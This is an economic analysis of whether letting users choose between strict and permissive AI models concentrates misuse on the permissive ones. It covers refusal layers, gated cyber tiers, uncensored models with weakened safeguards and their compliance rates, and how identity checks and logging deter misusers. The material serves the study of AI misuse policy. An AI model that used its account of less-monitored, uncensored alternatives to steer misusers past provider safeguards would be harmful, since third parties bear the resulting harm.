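# Whether a menu of refusal strictness concentrates misuse among users of permissive models

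## What is a menu of refusal strictness, and who offers one?

An AI model refuses when it declines to do what a user has asked, usually because the answer might help someone cause harm. Refusal strictness is how readily a model, or the filters its provider puts around it, decline requests that might be harmful. Some models are much stricter than others, and the same model can be more or less strict depending on its filters. When users can choose between options that differ in strictness, those options form a menu of refusal strictness. Of any two options open to a user, the one that refuses more is the strict model and the other is the permissive model.

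Providers offer permissive options because strict models also refuse people with lawful work to do. Computer security is the usual example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send to repair the code and an intruder might send to exploit it. The intruder is a misuser, a user who intends to do serious harm with the model's help. The programmer is a legitimate dual-use user, someone with a lawful purpose whose requests resemble a misuser's. Providers build permissive options for legitimate dual-use users, but misusers want them too. This report examines whether a choice of strictness draws misusers to the permissive options, how strongly, and what follows for monitoring and liability.

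### How a refusal comes about

Three layers can produce a refusal. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords. That tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so anyone who downloads the model gets the tendency too and can alter it. The provider may also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags something, the provider's system can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Account rules determine what the provider allows a particular customer, given the customer's age, employer or proof of identity. These rules often change how the provider applies the classifiers to that customer.

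Because of this layering, a provider can sell the same set of parameters as both a strict and a permissive product, and can change the strictness of either without retraining the model. Loosening usually unlocks only some of what a model refuses. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's rules for security work, customers could apply to unlock blocked activities that had a real defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, but an ordinary application could not unlock ransomware development or the mass theft of data.

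### Open, gated and market-wide menus

An open menu lets any user choose the strictness. A gated menu requires approval or proof of identity for the permissive option. A market-wide menu arises without anyone designing it, because different providers refuse different things and users can move between them. These menus exist at the same time, so a user who is denied one company's permissive option can still turn to other providers.

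Filters that developers can adjust come closest to a pure open menu. Google's Gemini API, which programmers use to build products on Google's models, lets a developer set how readily its filters block text in categories such as harassment or dangerous content. Some protections, including those for child safety, stay on at every setting. The setting changes the filters but not the model's training. The app's developer makes the choice, and its users may never learn that there was one.

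Providers sometimes assign a level of strictness instead of letting users choose it. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes a stricter version of ChatGPT that OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026 to every user it detects as under 18. Because users don't choose this version, it cannot sort them by what they want to do.

### The tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI offers a gated menu for cybersecurity called Daybreak. Everyone gets the Standard tier. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking reported vulnerabilities, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI's help page lists which models refuse less at each tier.

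| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation with Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
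| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with a separate approval |

Loosening refusals on newer models requires a more restricted tier. Blue loosens them on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the newer GPT-6.2 models as strict as they are for the public. Individual adults can apply for Blue, while Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Even after approval, the setting is off by default. An administrator must enable it for a user or project, and the user must then switch it on for the request. An approved security engineer who leaves it off gets the same refusals as anyone else, so strictness under Daybreak varies by request as well as by customer. Some refusals remain even with Red switched on.

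Anthropic's menu began in June 2026, when the company released one model under two names. The general public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that the company had deliberately tuned the safeguards conservatively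 and expected to route some legitimate work to the weaker model.

The two products are an unusually clean example because they had the same price and parameters and differed almost only in strictness. Most people would have gained nothing from Mythos. The people with a reason to want it were those whose requests set off the classifiers, a group that includes both security researchers and criminals.

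Both sides of the menu have since become more permissive. Version 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presented one model with two levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company expected the public version to intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users. The current version, 5.2, came out on 9 November, and Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the public version, flagged cybersecurity questions now usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

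The gate to Mythos has widened as well. Since October, under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants can seek one of three levels of access, and all three include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and the validation of vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, after an identity check, as can organisations.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
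- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. It covers up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data stay forbidden at every level, along with anything a user says is malicious. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. A customer with Red Team Access who asks about a biological virus is subject to the same biology filters as the public, and Anthropic runs a separate programme for life scientists. "Permissive" therefore describes a model in a particular subject area, since the same product can be permissive in one area and strict in another.

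An independent researcher can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model with loosened safeguards, but only for defensive work. The same researcher can get reduced refusals on several of OpenAI's older models, but has no ordinary way to get them on GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also planned a menu that it never offered. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. The launch slipped from December to early 2026, and in March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out, advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and some investors saw little to gain. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with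 AI instead of checking documents, and in internal tests the estimate was wrong for about one user in ten. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date. Even an accurate age check would not have tested users' intent, so adult mode would have been close to an open menu for adults.

### The width of the market-wide menu

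In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how much strictness varies across models in biology. In May 2026 they sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. Each set of three prompts posed the same kind of task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. All the prompts were framed as legitimate research. The researchers counted a response as a strict refusal if the model declined outright or deflected the task. On identical prompts, strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

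The team also wrote 15 control prompts with a harmful goal and no research framing, which any well-behaved model should refuse. Across a selection of the models, the two measures are only loosely related.

| Model | Refused, human proteins only | Refused, all research prompts | Refused, harmful control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 90.9% | 100% |
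| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 46.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 20.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A biologist choosing a model would look at the first column of figures, and a misuser would look at the last. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is among the more permissive models in the first column but among the strict ones in the last, so overall refusal rates are a poor guide to where misusers would go. The gap between models on harmful requests could attract misusers. It runs from 1.3% to 100%, slightly wider than the headline gap, though it rests on only 15 prompts. OpenAI offers both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and a developer could move from the first to the second without applying for access, so a provider's ordinary list of models can work as an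 open menu even if nobody designed it as one.

The figures describe each model as its provider served it in May 2026, filters included. Almost all (99.8%) of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason, a reference to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter was at work rather than the model's case-by-case judgement. Such figures go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts about human proteins more than twice as often as the version before it, and by September Anthropic was loosening its biology safeguards on Fable.

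All 19 models came as their makers released them. Users can also find uncensored models, which rarely or never refuse. Most are altered versions of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for names and descriptions that suggested weakened safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories with 43 million recorded downloads as of September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models altered for other reasons. One person can also account for many downloads.

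Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, a category that includes designing phishing messages, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The sample was small and Sokhansanj selected it for variety, so the averages may not hold for all 8,608. One of the five unaltered models complied with 39% of the prompts, so some of the variation in strictness exists before any alteration. The prompts dealt more with fraud, disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules than with mass harm. The models were also small enough to run on a powerful home computer, and a willing answer from a weak model may be of little use to a misuser.

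Until recently, using an uncensored model generally meant running it oneself. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Companies have now begun to sell access to uncensored models. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports on Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest model, released at the end of August 2026, is a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 earlier that month. Abliteration promotes its model for offensive security work that other models refuse, and Wright thinks its likely customers are developers annoyed by refusals from models like Fable 5. Abliteration's models still will not write text describing child sexual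 abuse or self-harm.

### Three things "concentrates" can mean

The claim that a menu concentrates misuse on permissive models can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others. To see how they differ, suppose there are 1,000,000 users, including 1,000 misusers, and that 100,000 of the users, including 400 of the misusers, choose the permissive option.

The claim may be about the misuse rate, the share of an option's users who are misusers. That rate is 400 in 100,000 (0.4%) on the permissive option and 600 in 900,000 (about 0.07%) on the strict one. The rate is six times as high on the permissive option, but 99.6% of its users are not misusers.

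Or the claim may be about the misuse share, the share of all misusers who are on a given option. Here the permissive option has 40%, so most misusers are on the strict one in spite of the sixfold difference in rates. A simple identity connects the two measures:

misuse rate on an option ÷ misuse rate in the whole population = the option's misuse share ÷ its share of all users

In the example both sides equal 4, since 0.4% is four times 0.1% and 40% is four times 10%. An option's share of all misusers therefore depends on its size as well as its misuse rate. A niche service with 1,000 users, 50 of them misusers, has a misuse rate of 5%, which is fifty times the average, but it has only a twentieth of all misusers. A popular option with 800,000 users and 800 misusers has four fifths of all misusers, even though its misuse rate is average.

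The third claim is that the menu increases total misuse. Suppose the strict model gives one misuser in ten the help they want, and the permissive model gives it to one in two. If only the strict model existed, 100 of the 1,000 misusers would succeed. With both on offer, 60 of the 600 on the strict model and 200 of the 400 on the permissive one succeed, for a total of 260. But perhaps those 400 would otherwise have run an uncensored model at home, with the same success rate. Then the total would have been 260 anyway, and the menu has only changed where the misuse happens. The misuse rate and the misuse share are the same in both cases, so a provider cannot tell from the number of misusers on its permissive tier whether the tier has added any harm.

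## Why would a choice of strictness sort users by intent?

The argument that misusers will gather on permissive models comes from the economics of hidden information. In many markets, one side knows something important that the other does not, as when drivers know more about their own habits than their insurers do. AI providers have a similar problem because they often cannot tell who is sending a request or why, as Wybitul notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). But when users can choose between a strict and a permissive model, their choice may reveal something about them.

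### Hidden quality and hidden risk

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how much damage hidden information can do. Owners know whether their car is good but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which is too low for most owners of good cars to want to sell.

In a dollar version of Akerlof's numerical example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. Cutting the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every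 car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof applied the same reasoning to health insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the bills of sick customers, the healthiest customers leave, the average bill goes up, and the new premium is too low as well. Economists call it adverse selection when the customers who cost a seller the most are the most likely to choose its offer and the seller cannot identify them.

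Akerlof's customers either take an offer or stay out of the market. A menu of strictness gives people two versions of a product, which is closer to the problem in Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). In their model, insurers compete by offering contracts that differ in both premium and cover. Customers differ only in their risk of an accident, which they know but the insurers don't.

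A single contract for everyone cannot last in this market. If both groups pay the same premium, low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones. A rival can then offer slightly less cover at a noticeably lower premium. Low-risk customers will switch, while high-risk customers will stay because they expect to need the cover. The original insurer is left with only high-risk customers and loses money. If any arrangement lasts, it is a pair of contracts, with each group preferring a different one. This is a form of screening, which means designing offers or checks so that people reveal their hidden type through what they choose or can prove.

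This separation harms only the low-risk customers. Suppose every driver has $100,000 and would lose $36,000 in an accident. High-risk drivers have a 20% chance of an accident and low-risk drivers a 10% chance. Competition forces insurers to break even on each contract, so high-risk drivers pay $7,200 for full cover. Full cover for low-risk drivers alone would cost $3,600, but high-risk drivers would buy that contract too, and it would lose money. Insurers therefore have to reduce the cover in the cheap contract until high-risk drivers no longer want it. If people's satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk, the cheap contract can pay out only about $4,700 of the $36,000 loss, for a premium of about $470. High-risk drivers get the same contract they would have got as the only customers, while low-risk drivers go without cover they would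 have bought at a price that matched their risk.

The sorting works because high-risk drivers always want extra cover more than low-risk drivers do. Starting from the same contract, a high-risk driver in this example would give up 2.25 times as much as a low-risk driver for one more dollar of payout. This is the single-crossing condition: whatever the starting point, one type values an extra unit of the feature more than the other type does. The name comes from a graph, where a curve through all the contracts that a high-risk driver finds equally good crosses the matching curve for a low-risk driver only once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize that Akerlof, Stiglitz and Michael Spence shared for this work, notes that similar conditions appear throughout modern microeconomics.

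Insurance customers can be sorted by risk even if they don't know their own risk precisely. According to Rothschild and Stiglitz, it is enough that people with different risks also differ in some characteristic connected with buying insurance, and that insurers discover the connection. With AI models, that characteristic would be how much a user wants the answers that a strict model withholds.

### The user's choice as an inequality

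Some work on AI safety assumes that users sort themselves this way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from problems in game theory, includes a scenario about two rival AI companies. If one enforces strict safeguards while the other quietly loosens its own, most malicious users move to the looser company, along with high-paying customers whose requests are borderline. The scenario stipulates this movement without evidence. Whether users would actually move depends on what each of them would gain and lose.

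A user gains from the permissive model only on requests that it would answer and the strict model would refuse. Against that gain stand four possible costs. A user chooses the permissive model if:

value of the answers that only the permissive model gives > extra price + extra effort + lost quality + extra exposure

Effort includes applying for access or setting up a model at home. Lost quality is the harm to all the user's other work if the permissive model is less capable. Exposure is the risk that someone will trace the requests to the user. Any of the four can be negative. For example, a model running on the user's own computer may be cheaper and more private than a strict one.

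Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated a choice model of this general kind, in which users weigh the quality of a model's responses against the chance that it will refuse. The proprietary models in their data gave better responses than the open-source ones but refused more, so users who move to a permissive model in the market-wide menu often get worse responses.

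The following invented figures show how the inequality works for four users over a month.

| User | Requests only the permissive model answers | Value of each answer | Total value | Extra cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 1 | $2 | $2 | $30 | Strict |
| Security researcher | 40 | $5 | $200 | $30 | Permissive |
| Fraudster | 20 | $10 | $200 | $30 | Permissive |
| Fraudster afraid of being traced | 20 | $10 | $200 | $280 | Strict |

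The security researcher and the first fraudster place the same total value on the refused answers and face the same cost, so they make the same choice. A menu of strictness sorts people by how much they want those answers, so it sorts them by intent only to the extent that people with bad intentions want them more than others do.

Let m be the share of misusers for whom the inequality holds, and h the share of other users for whom it holds. By the identity in the previous section, the permissive model's misuse rate is above the population average when its share of all misusers, m, is greater than its share of all users. Its share of all users is an average of m and h, weighted by the size of each group, so the permissive model has the higher misuse rate whenever m is greater than h, however rare misusers are.

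If the extra cost is the same for everybody, m is greater than h whenever misusers are more likely than other users to be refused answers worth more to them than that cost. This seems likely for most menus, because misusers want the kind of help that safeguards are meant to refuse, while most people, like most of Fable's users at launch, are rarely refused. The comparison is less certain if misusers face higher costs than other people, because their greater benefit then has to outweigh those higher costs.

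*Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2018) gives a more general version of the condition. It covers choices between lotteries, and a model that may or may not refuse is a lottery to the user. Suppose users can be ranked by some trait so that the advantage of one lottery over another changes sign at most once along the ranking. Then everyone below some point chooses one option and everyone above it chooses the other. The value of refused answers can serve as that trait if costs are equal, but intent cannot, because the security researcher belongs next to the fraudster in the ranking despite having good intentions.

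How much misusers gain from switching to a permissive model also depends on which requests it answers. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was permissive only towards the research prompts. Switching to it from a stricter model would therefore benefit a biologist far more than a misuser whose purpose was obvious. A misuser who could pass off a harmful request as research might benefit as much as the biologist, but might also get some answers from the stricter model and so have less reason to switch.

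Misusers also may not mind refusals more than other users do. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses, and found that the user's motivation had a negligible effect on how they reacted to a refusal. The way the model responded mattered much more. If a refusal annoys a fraudster and a curious student equally, the single-crossing condition does not hold for that request. The fraudster may still have more to gain from switching, because he runs into refusals more often or because more money depends on the answer. The participants also only rated responses and did not have the option to change providers, so their ratings may not predict who would switch.

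When insurance separates customers by risk, low-risk customers accept less cover. Harmless users lose out in a similar way here. Those on the strict model have some innocent requests refused, and legitimate dual-use users who switch to the permissive model pay more, spend more time or get lower-quality answers. The refusals that inconvenience harmless users also give misusers a reason to leave the strict model.

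### The sorting in an example population

If 80% of the 1,000 misusers in the earlier example and 5% of the other 999,000 users choose the permissive model, it has 800 misusers among 50,750 users, a misuse rate of 1.58%. The strict model has the remaining 200 misusers among 949,250 users, a rate of about 0.02%.

The misuse rate is about 75 times as high on the permissive model as on the strict one, although misusers are only 16 times as likely as other users to choose the permissive model. The first ratio is larger because sorting raises the permissive model's rate to about 16 times the population average of 0.1% and also lowers the strict model's rate to about a fifth of that average. A ratio of 75 can therefore make the permissive model's users seem more dangerous than they are.

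More than 98% of the permissive model's users are harmless. Knowing only that someone chose this model raises the chance that they are a misuser from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63. Misusers would make up most of its users only if fewer than 800 of the 999,000 other users chose it. That could happen with a product that has almost no lawful use, or one that lawful users have never heard of.

The 80% and 5% are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. The table below uses the same 1,000,000 users but varies their choices.

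| Case | Misusers choosing permissive | Others choosing permissive | Misuse rate, permissive | Misuse rate, strict | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 5% | 1.58% | 0.02% | 75 |
| Fewer refusals of innocent requests | 80% | 1% | 7.41% | 0.02% | 367 |
| Many legitimate dual-use users | 80% | 40% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 6 |
| Permissive model is the default | 99% | 95% | 0.10% | 0.02% | 5 |
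| Misusers fear being watched | 6% | 5% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 1.2 |

### What strengthens or weakens the sorting

A permissive model's misuse rate can rise because the strict model now works better for harmless users. Suppose the provider improves the strict model's filters so that they stop refusing innocent requests but still catch harmful ones. Many harmless users then no longer need the permissive model. If the share of harmless users who choose it falls from 5% to 1%, its misuse rate rises from 1.58% to 7.41%, even though it has the same 800 misusers as before. Anthropic's loosening of Fable's safeguards could have this effect on Mythos, if the change mainly reduced refusals of lawful users and the same number of misusers got through the gate.

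Legitimate dual-use users, by contrast, lower the permissive model's misuse rate. If 40% of harmless users have reason to choose that model, its misuse rate drops to 0.20% and the ratio falls from 75 to 6. The permissive model still has 80% of all misusers, because adding harmless users lowers the rate without reducing the number of misusers.

Many people never choose between models. Some don't know that a more permissive one exists, and others use an app whose developer chose for them, which puts misusers and harmless users on the same model. When the strict model is the default, this inertia probably strengthens the sorting, because misusers who are repeatedly refused have more reason than most people to look for an alternative.

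If the permissive model is the default, few harmless users will bother to switch. In the table, 95% of harmless users and 99% of misusers stay, so the permissive model's misuse rate is almost the same as the population average. The ratio of 5 comes almost entirely from the unusually low rate on the strict model, whose few users deliberately chose it. The menu therefore separates out a small group of especially safe users, but we can infer very little about the users who stay.

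A large gap in quality also weakens the sorting. If the permissive model is much less capable, moving to it makes the user's other work worse. The answers that only the permissive model gives may also be of little use, because it can lack the ability to help even when it doesn't refuse. Misusers with easy tasks, such as writing fraudulent messages, may still move, while those whose plans need the most capable model may stay with the strict one and try to get what they can from it. Misusers could then be more numerous on the permissive model but less dangerous on average, and a misuse rate does not measure that difference in danger.

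Fear of being watched can remove the sorting almost completely. Suppose the permissive model is as good as the strict one and costs the same, but the provider checks each customer's identity and keeps a record of their requests. Most legitimate professionals find this a small inconvenience, so 5% of harmless users still choose the permissive model. Only 60 of the 1,000 misusers do, because they could go to prison if caught. The permissive model now has 60 misusers among 50,010 users, or 0.12%, and the strict model has 940 among 949,990, or 0.10%. Misusers are only about 1.2 times as common on the permissive model, so choosing it is almost no evidence of a person's intent.

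If only 20 misusers took the risk, the permissive model would have the lower misuse rate, 0.04% compared with 0.10%. Economists call this advantageous selection, in which the least costly customers are the most likely to choose an offer. *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) reports that researchers have found it in some insurance markets.

Spence's work on education explains why a check of this kind can separate people when the menu alone cannot. In Spence's model, employers can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. More productive people find education easier to get, so they can get enough of it to distinguish themselves, even if it teaches them nothing useful. The Academy stresses that such a signal works only if the burden of sending it differs sufficiently between people. A price of $30 a month costs the researcher and the fraudster the same.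 Putting a real name on every request is a far greater burden for the fraudster, so it can distinguish the two even when they want exactly the same answers.

Exposure has the opposite effect when the permissive option is an uncensored model on the user's own computer. A misuser who chooses it gets the answers that the strict provider refuses to give and also escapes that provider's monitoring. A security researcher with nothing to hide gains less from that privacy, though some researchers will value it for their clients' sake. Since the exposure term is negative, misusers should be more inclined to choose such a model than the value of its answers alone would suggest. The same misuser may therefore avoid the permissive tier of a gated menu but seek out permissive models on the market-wide menu.

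### Where the insurance analogy fails

The biggest difference between insurance and AI is who pays for the harm. *The IO of Selection Markets* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2021) defines a selection market as one where customers differ in how much they cost the seller as well as in how much they will pay. An insurer pays for its customers' accidents, so it loses money if it attracts the people most likely to have them. AI misuse mostly harms third parties, such as fraud victims, and the provider may never have to pay for that harm.

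If each of the 800 misusers on the permissive model caused $10,000 of harm to other people, the total would be $8 million, or about $158 for each of the model's 50,750 users. An insurer with that cost would have to raise its premiums or change its contracts. An AI provider that bore 5% of the harm would lose about $8 per user, and one that bore none would collect the misusers' subscription fees without paying for any of the harm. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when companies release AI and similarly assume that a company whose technology turns out to be unsafe is liable for only part of the harm to society.

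The feedback that makes Akerlof's market collapse is weaker for AI models. In health insurance, sick customers raise the premium, which drives out healthy ones. On a permissive AI model, misusers can accumulate without raising the price, and harmless users may have no reason to notice. Insurers also compete to attract low-risk customers, but an AI company that bears little of the harm from misuse has less reason to care which customers it gets. Adverse selection could therefore persist for longer in AI than in insurance, with the harm falling on other people.

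There is also no fair contract to offer misusers. A high-risk driver has done nothing wrong, and an insurer is happy to sell that driver full cover at a price that reflects the risk. The insurer's problem is solved once drivers' choices show which risk group they belong to. An AI provider that got every misuser onto one product would still have to decide what to do with them, since no subscription fee would make it acceptable to help someone build a weapon. The same product would also have legitimate dual-use users.

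Rothschild and Stiglitz also assume that each customer buys only one contract, an assumption they call objectionable but defend. Insurers can enforce it, for example by refusing to pay for losses that another policy covers. AI users, however, can easily use several models. In their podcast *One LLM to rule them all?*, recorded in May 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discuss Fradkin's finding that apps often use several at the same time. A misuser could use a capable strict model for ordinary work and turn to a permissive one only after a refusal. That would remove most of the quality loss from the inequality, so more misusers would find the permissive model worth having.

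Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko reached a similar result for insurance when they revisited the 1976 model. They let customers hold extra contracts that their other insurers didn't know about. Everyone then holds the same basic contract, and high-risk customers buy a supplement that brings them up to full cover.

If everybody who chose the permissive model in the starting case also kept using the strict one, the strict model's 1,000,000 users would include all 1,000 misusers. Its misuse rate would be 0.1%, and the ratio between the two models' misuse rates would fall from 75 to about 16. But misusers might send the strict model only the harmless parts of their work. Counting users would then understate how concentrated harmful requests were on the permissive model.

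Even when users choose only one model, what a provider can learn from that choice depends on the other models available. Rothschild and Stiglitz make this point about insurance, adding that each insurer ignores how its own offer affects what its rivals can learn. If no uncensored models existed, anyone who wanted the refused answers might apply for a gated permissive tier. When uncensored models are freely available, misusers who can manage with a weaker model can get those answers more easily without applying, so the people who still apply are more likely to be legitimate. Conversely, if a rival tightens its safeguards, some of its misusers may move to a provider that has changed nothing, raising that provider's misuse rate.

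## Do people sort themselves by risk in insurance markets?

The theory in the previous section predicts that people who know they are high-risk will choose more insurance. Economists have been testing this prediction since the 1980s. Insurance is well suited to such tests because insurers record which contract each customer chose and what happened to that customer afterwards. In some markets, high-risk people do buy more cover. In others there is no pattern, and in a few the people with the most cover are the safest.

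### The positive correlation test

Economists usually use the positive correlation test. They check whether, among customers who look the same to the insurer, those who chose more cover also had more losses. Suppose an insurer offers the same prices to all 40-year-old men in one town who have the same car and the same driving record. If 8% of those with basic cover have an accident during the year, and 10% of those with comprehensive cover do, cover and risk are positively correlated. The men may have known something about their driving that the insurer didn't.

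The customers being compared have to look alike to the insurer because, as Chiappori (1999) points out in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, people don't choose their risk class. An insurer might offer novices only contracts with a high premium and a large deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Novices would then have less cover and more accidents than other drivers, but not because of anything they chose. Researchers who lack information the insurer has, such as drivers' accident records, may also wrongly assume that only the driver knows about a risk that the insurer already charges for.

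Chiappori and Salanié (2002), in *Testing Contract Theory*, describe the test as a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

a customer chooses full cover if a(X) + ε > 0

a customer has an accident if b(X) + η > 0

X is everything the insurer knows about the customer, and a(X) and b(X) are the parts of the customer's choice of cover and accident risk that X predicts. ε and η are the parts it doesn't predict. If ε and η are positively correlated, customers who bought more cover than X predicts also tended to have more accidents than it predicts.

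Even then, the correlation has two possible explanations. One is selection, where bad drivers buy comprehensive cover because they expect to need it. The other is moral hazard, where having an option changes behaviour: drivers with comprehensive cover may take less care because an accident costs them less. Both produce the same correlation, but with cause and effect reversed. Researchers can separate them by assigning contracts at random, but not from a single year's records of who bought what.

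Another problem is that insurers learn about claims rather than accidents. If two equally careful drivers each do $400 of damage to their own cars, the one with a $250 deductible claims $150, but the one with a $500 deductible has nothing to claim, so the insurer never learns of that accident. The driver with more cover then looks riskier only because of the contract. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) describes one solution, which is to count only accidents whose damage exceeds the higher deductible, since either driver could claim for those. Many researchers instead count only accidents that involve injuries or several vehicles.

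### Mixed results from car insurance

The best-known test found no evidence that drivers sort themselves by risk. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, Chiappori and Salanié (2000) studied thousands of French drivers who had held a licence for one to three years. They had almost all the information that insurers used to set premiums, and they compared drivers who bought only the compulsory cover for harm to others with drivers who also insured their own cars. They ran the test in several ways, including looking for a correlation between cover and accidents within groups of drivers with identical characteristics. In every version, drivers with more cover were no more likely to have accidents.

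However, an earlier American study by Puelz and Snow, published in 1994, reported that riskier customers of an insurer in Georgia chose lower deductibles. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse then ran a similar analysis on drivers in Quebec, but added each driver's accident risk, predicted from observable characteristics. According to Chiappori, the predicted risk was strongly related to the choice of deductible, and once this was included, whether the driver had actually had an accident no longer mattered. Puelz and Snow's result may therefore have reflected information that the insurer already had.

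The French result may depend on the drivers' inexperience. In a 2005 study of new customers at an Israeli insurer, Cohen also found no correlation among people who had been driving for less than three years. Among more experienced drivers, those who chose the low deductible made 36% more claims than those who chose the standard one. New drivers may not yet know how risky they are, so they can't choose coverage on that basis. But inexperience can't explain all the findings. Cohen and Siegelman report a Japanese study that found no correlation among either new or experienced drivers, and Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later found a positive correlation in French data.

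Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a correlation in Danish car insurance when they expressed cover relative to the premium, but not when they expressed it in money. In Germany, Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2012) found that the extent of hidden information depended on the level of cover and the risk insured.

Unlike new drivers, misusers know what they intend to do. But they may not know which model will help them, and they learn that by being refused. Sorting on a refusal menu might therefore start weak and grow stronger as users gain experience, as it seems to have done among the Israeli drivers.

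Another French study, by Richaudeau, found that drivers who covered more miles were more likely to buy comprehensive insurance but were no more dangerous per mile. Similarly, people who use AI all day will run into more refusals than occasional users, so they have more reason to want a permissive model. They will also send more requests that a filter flags, so a provider could mistake heavy use for bad intent unless it compares people who use the model about the same amount.

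### Annuities: the same customers sort on one feature and not another

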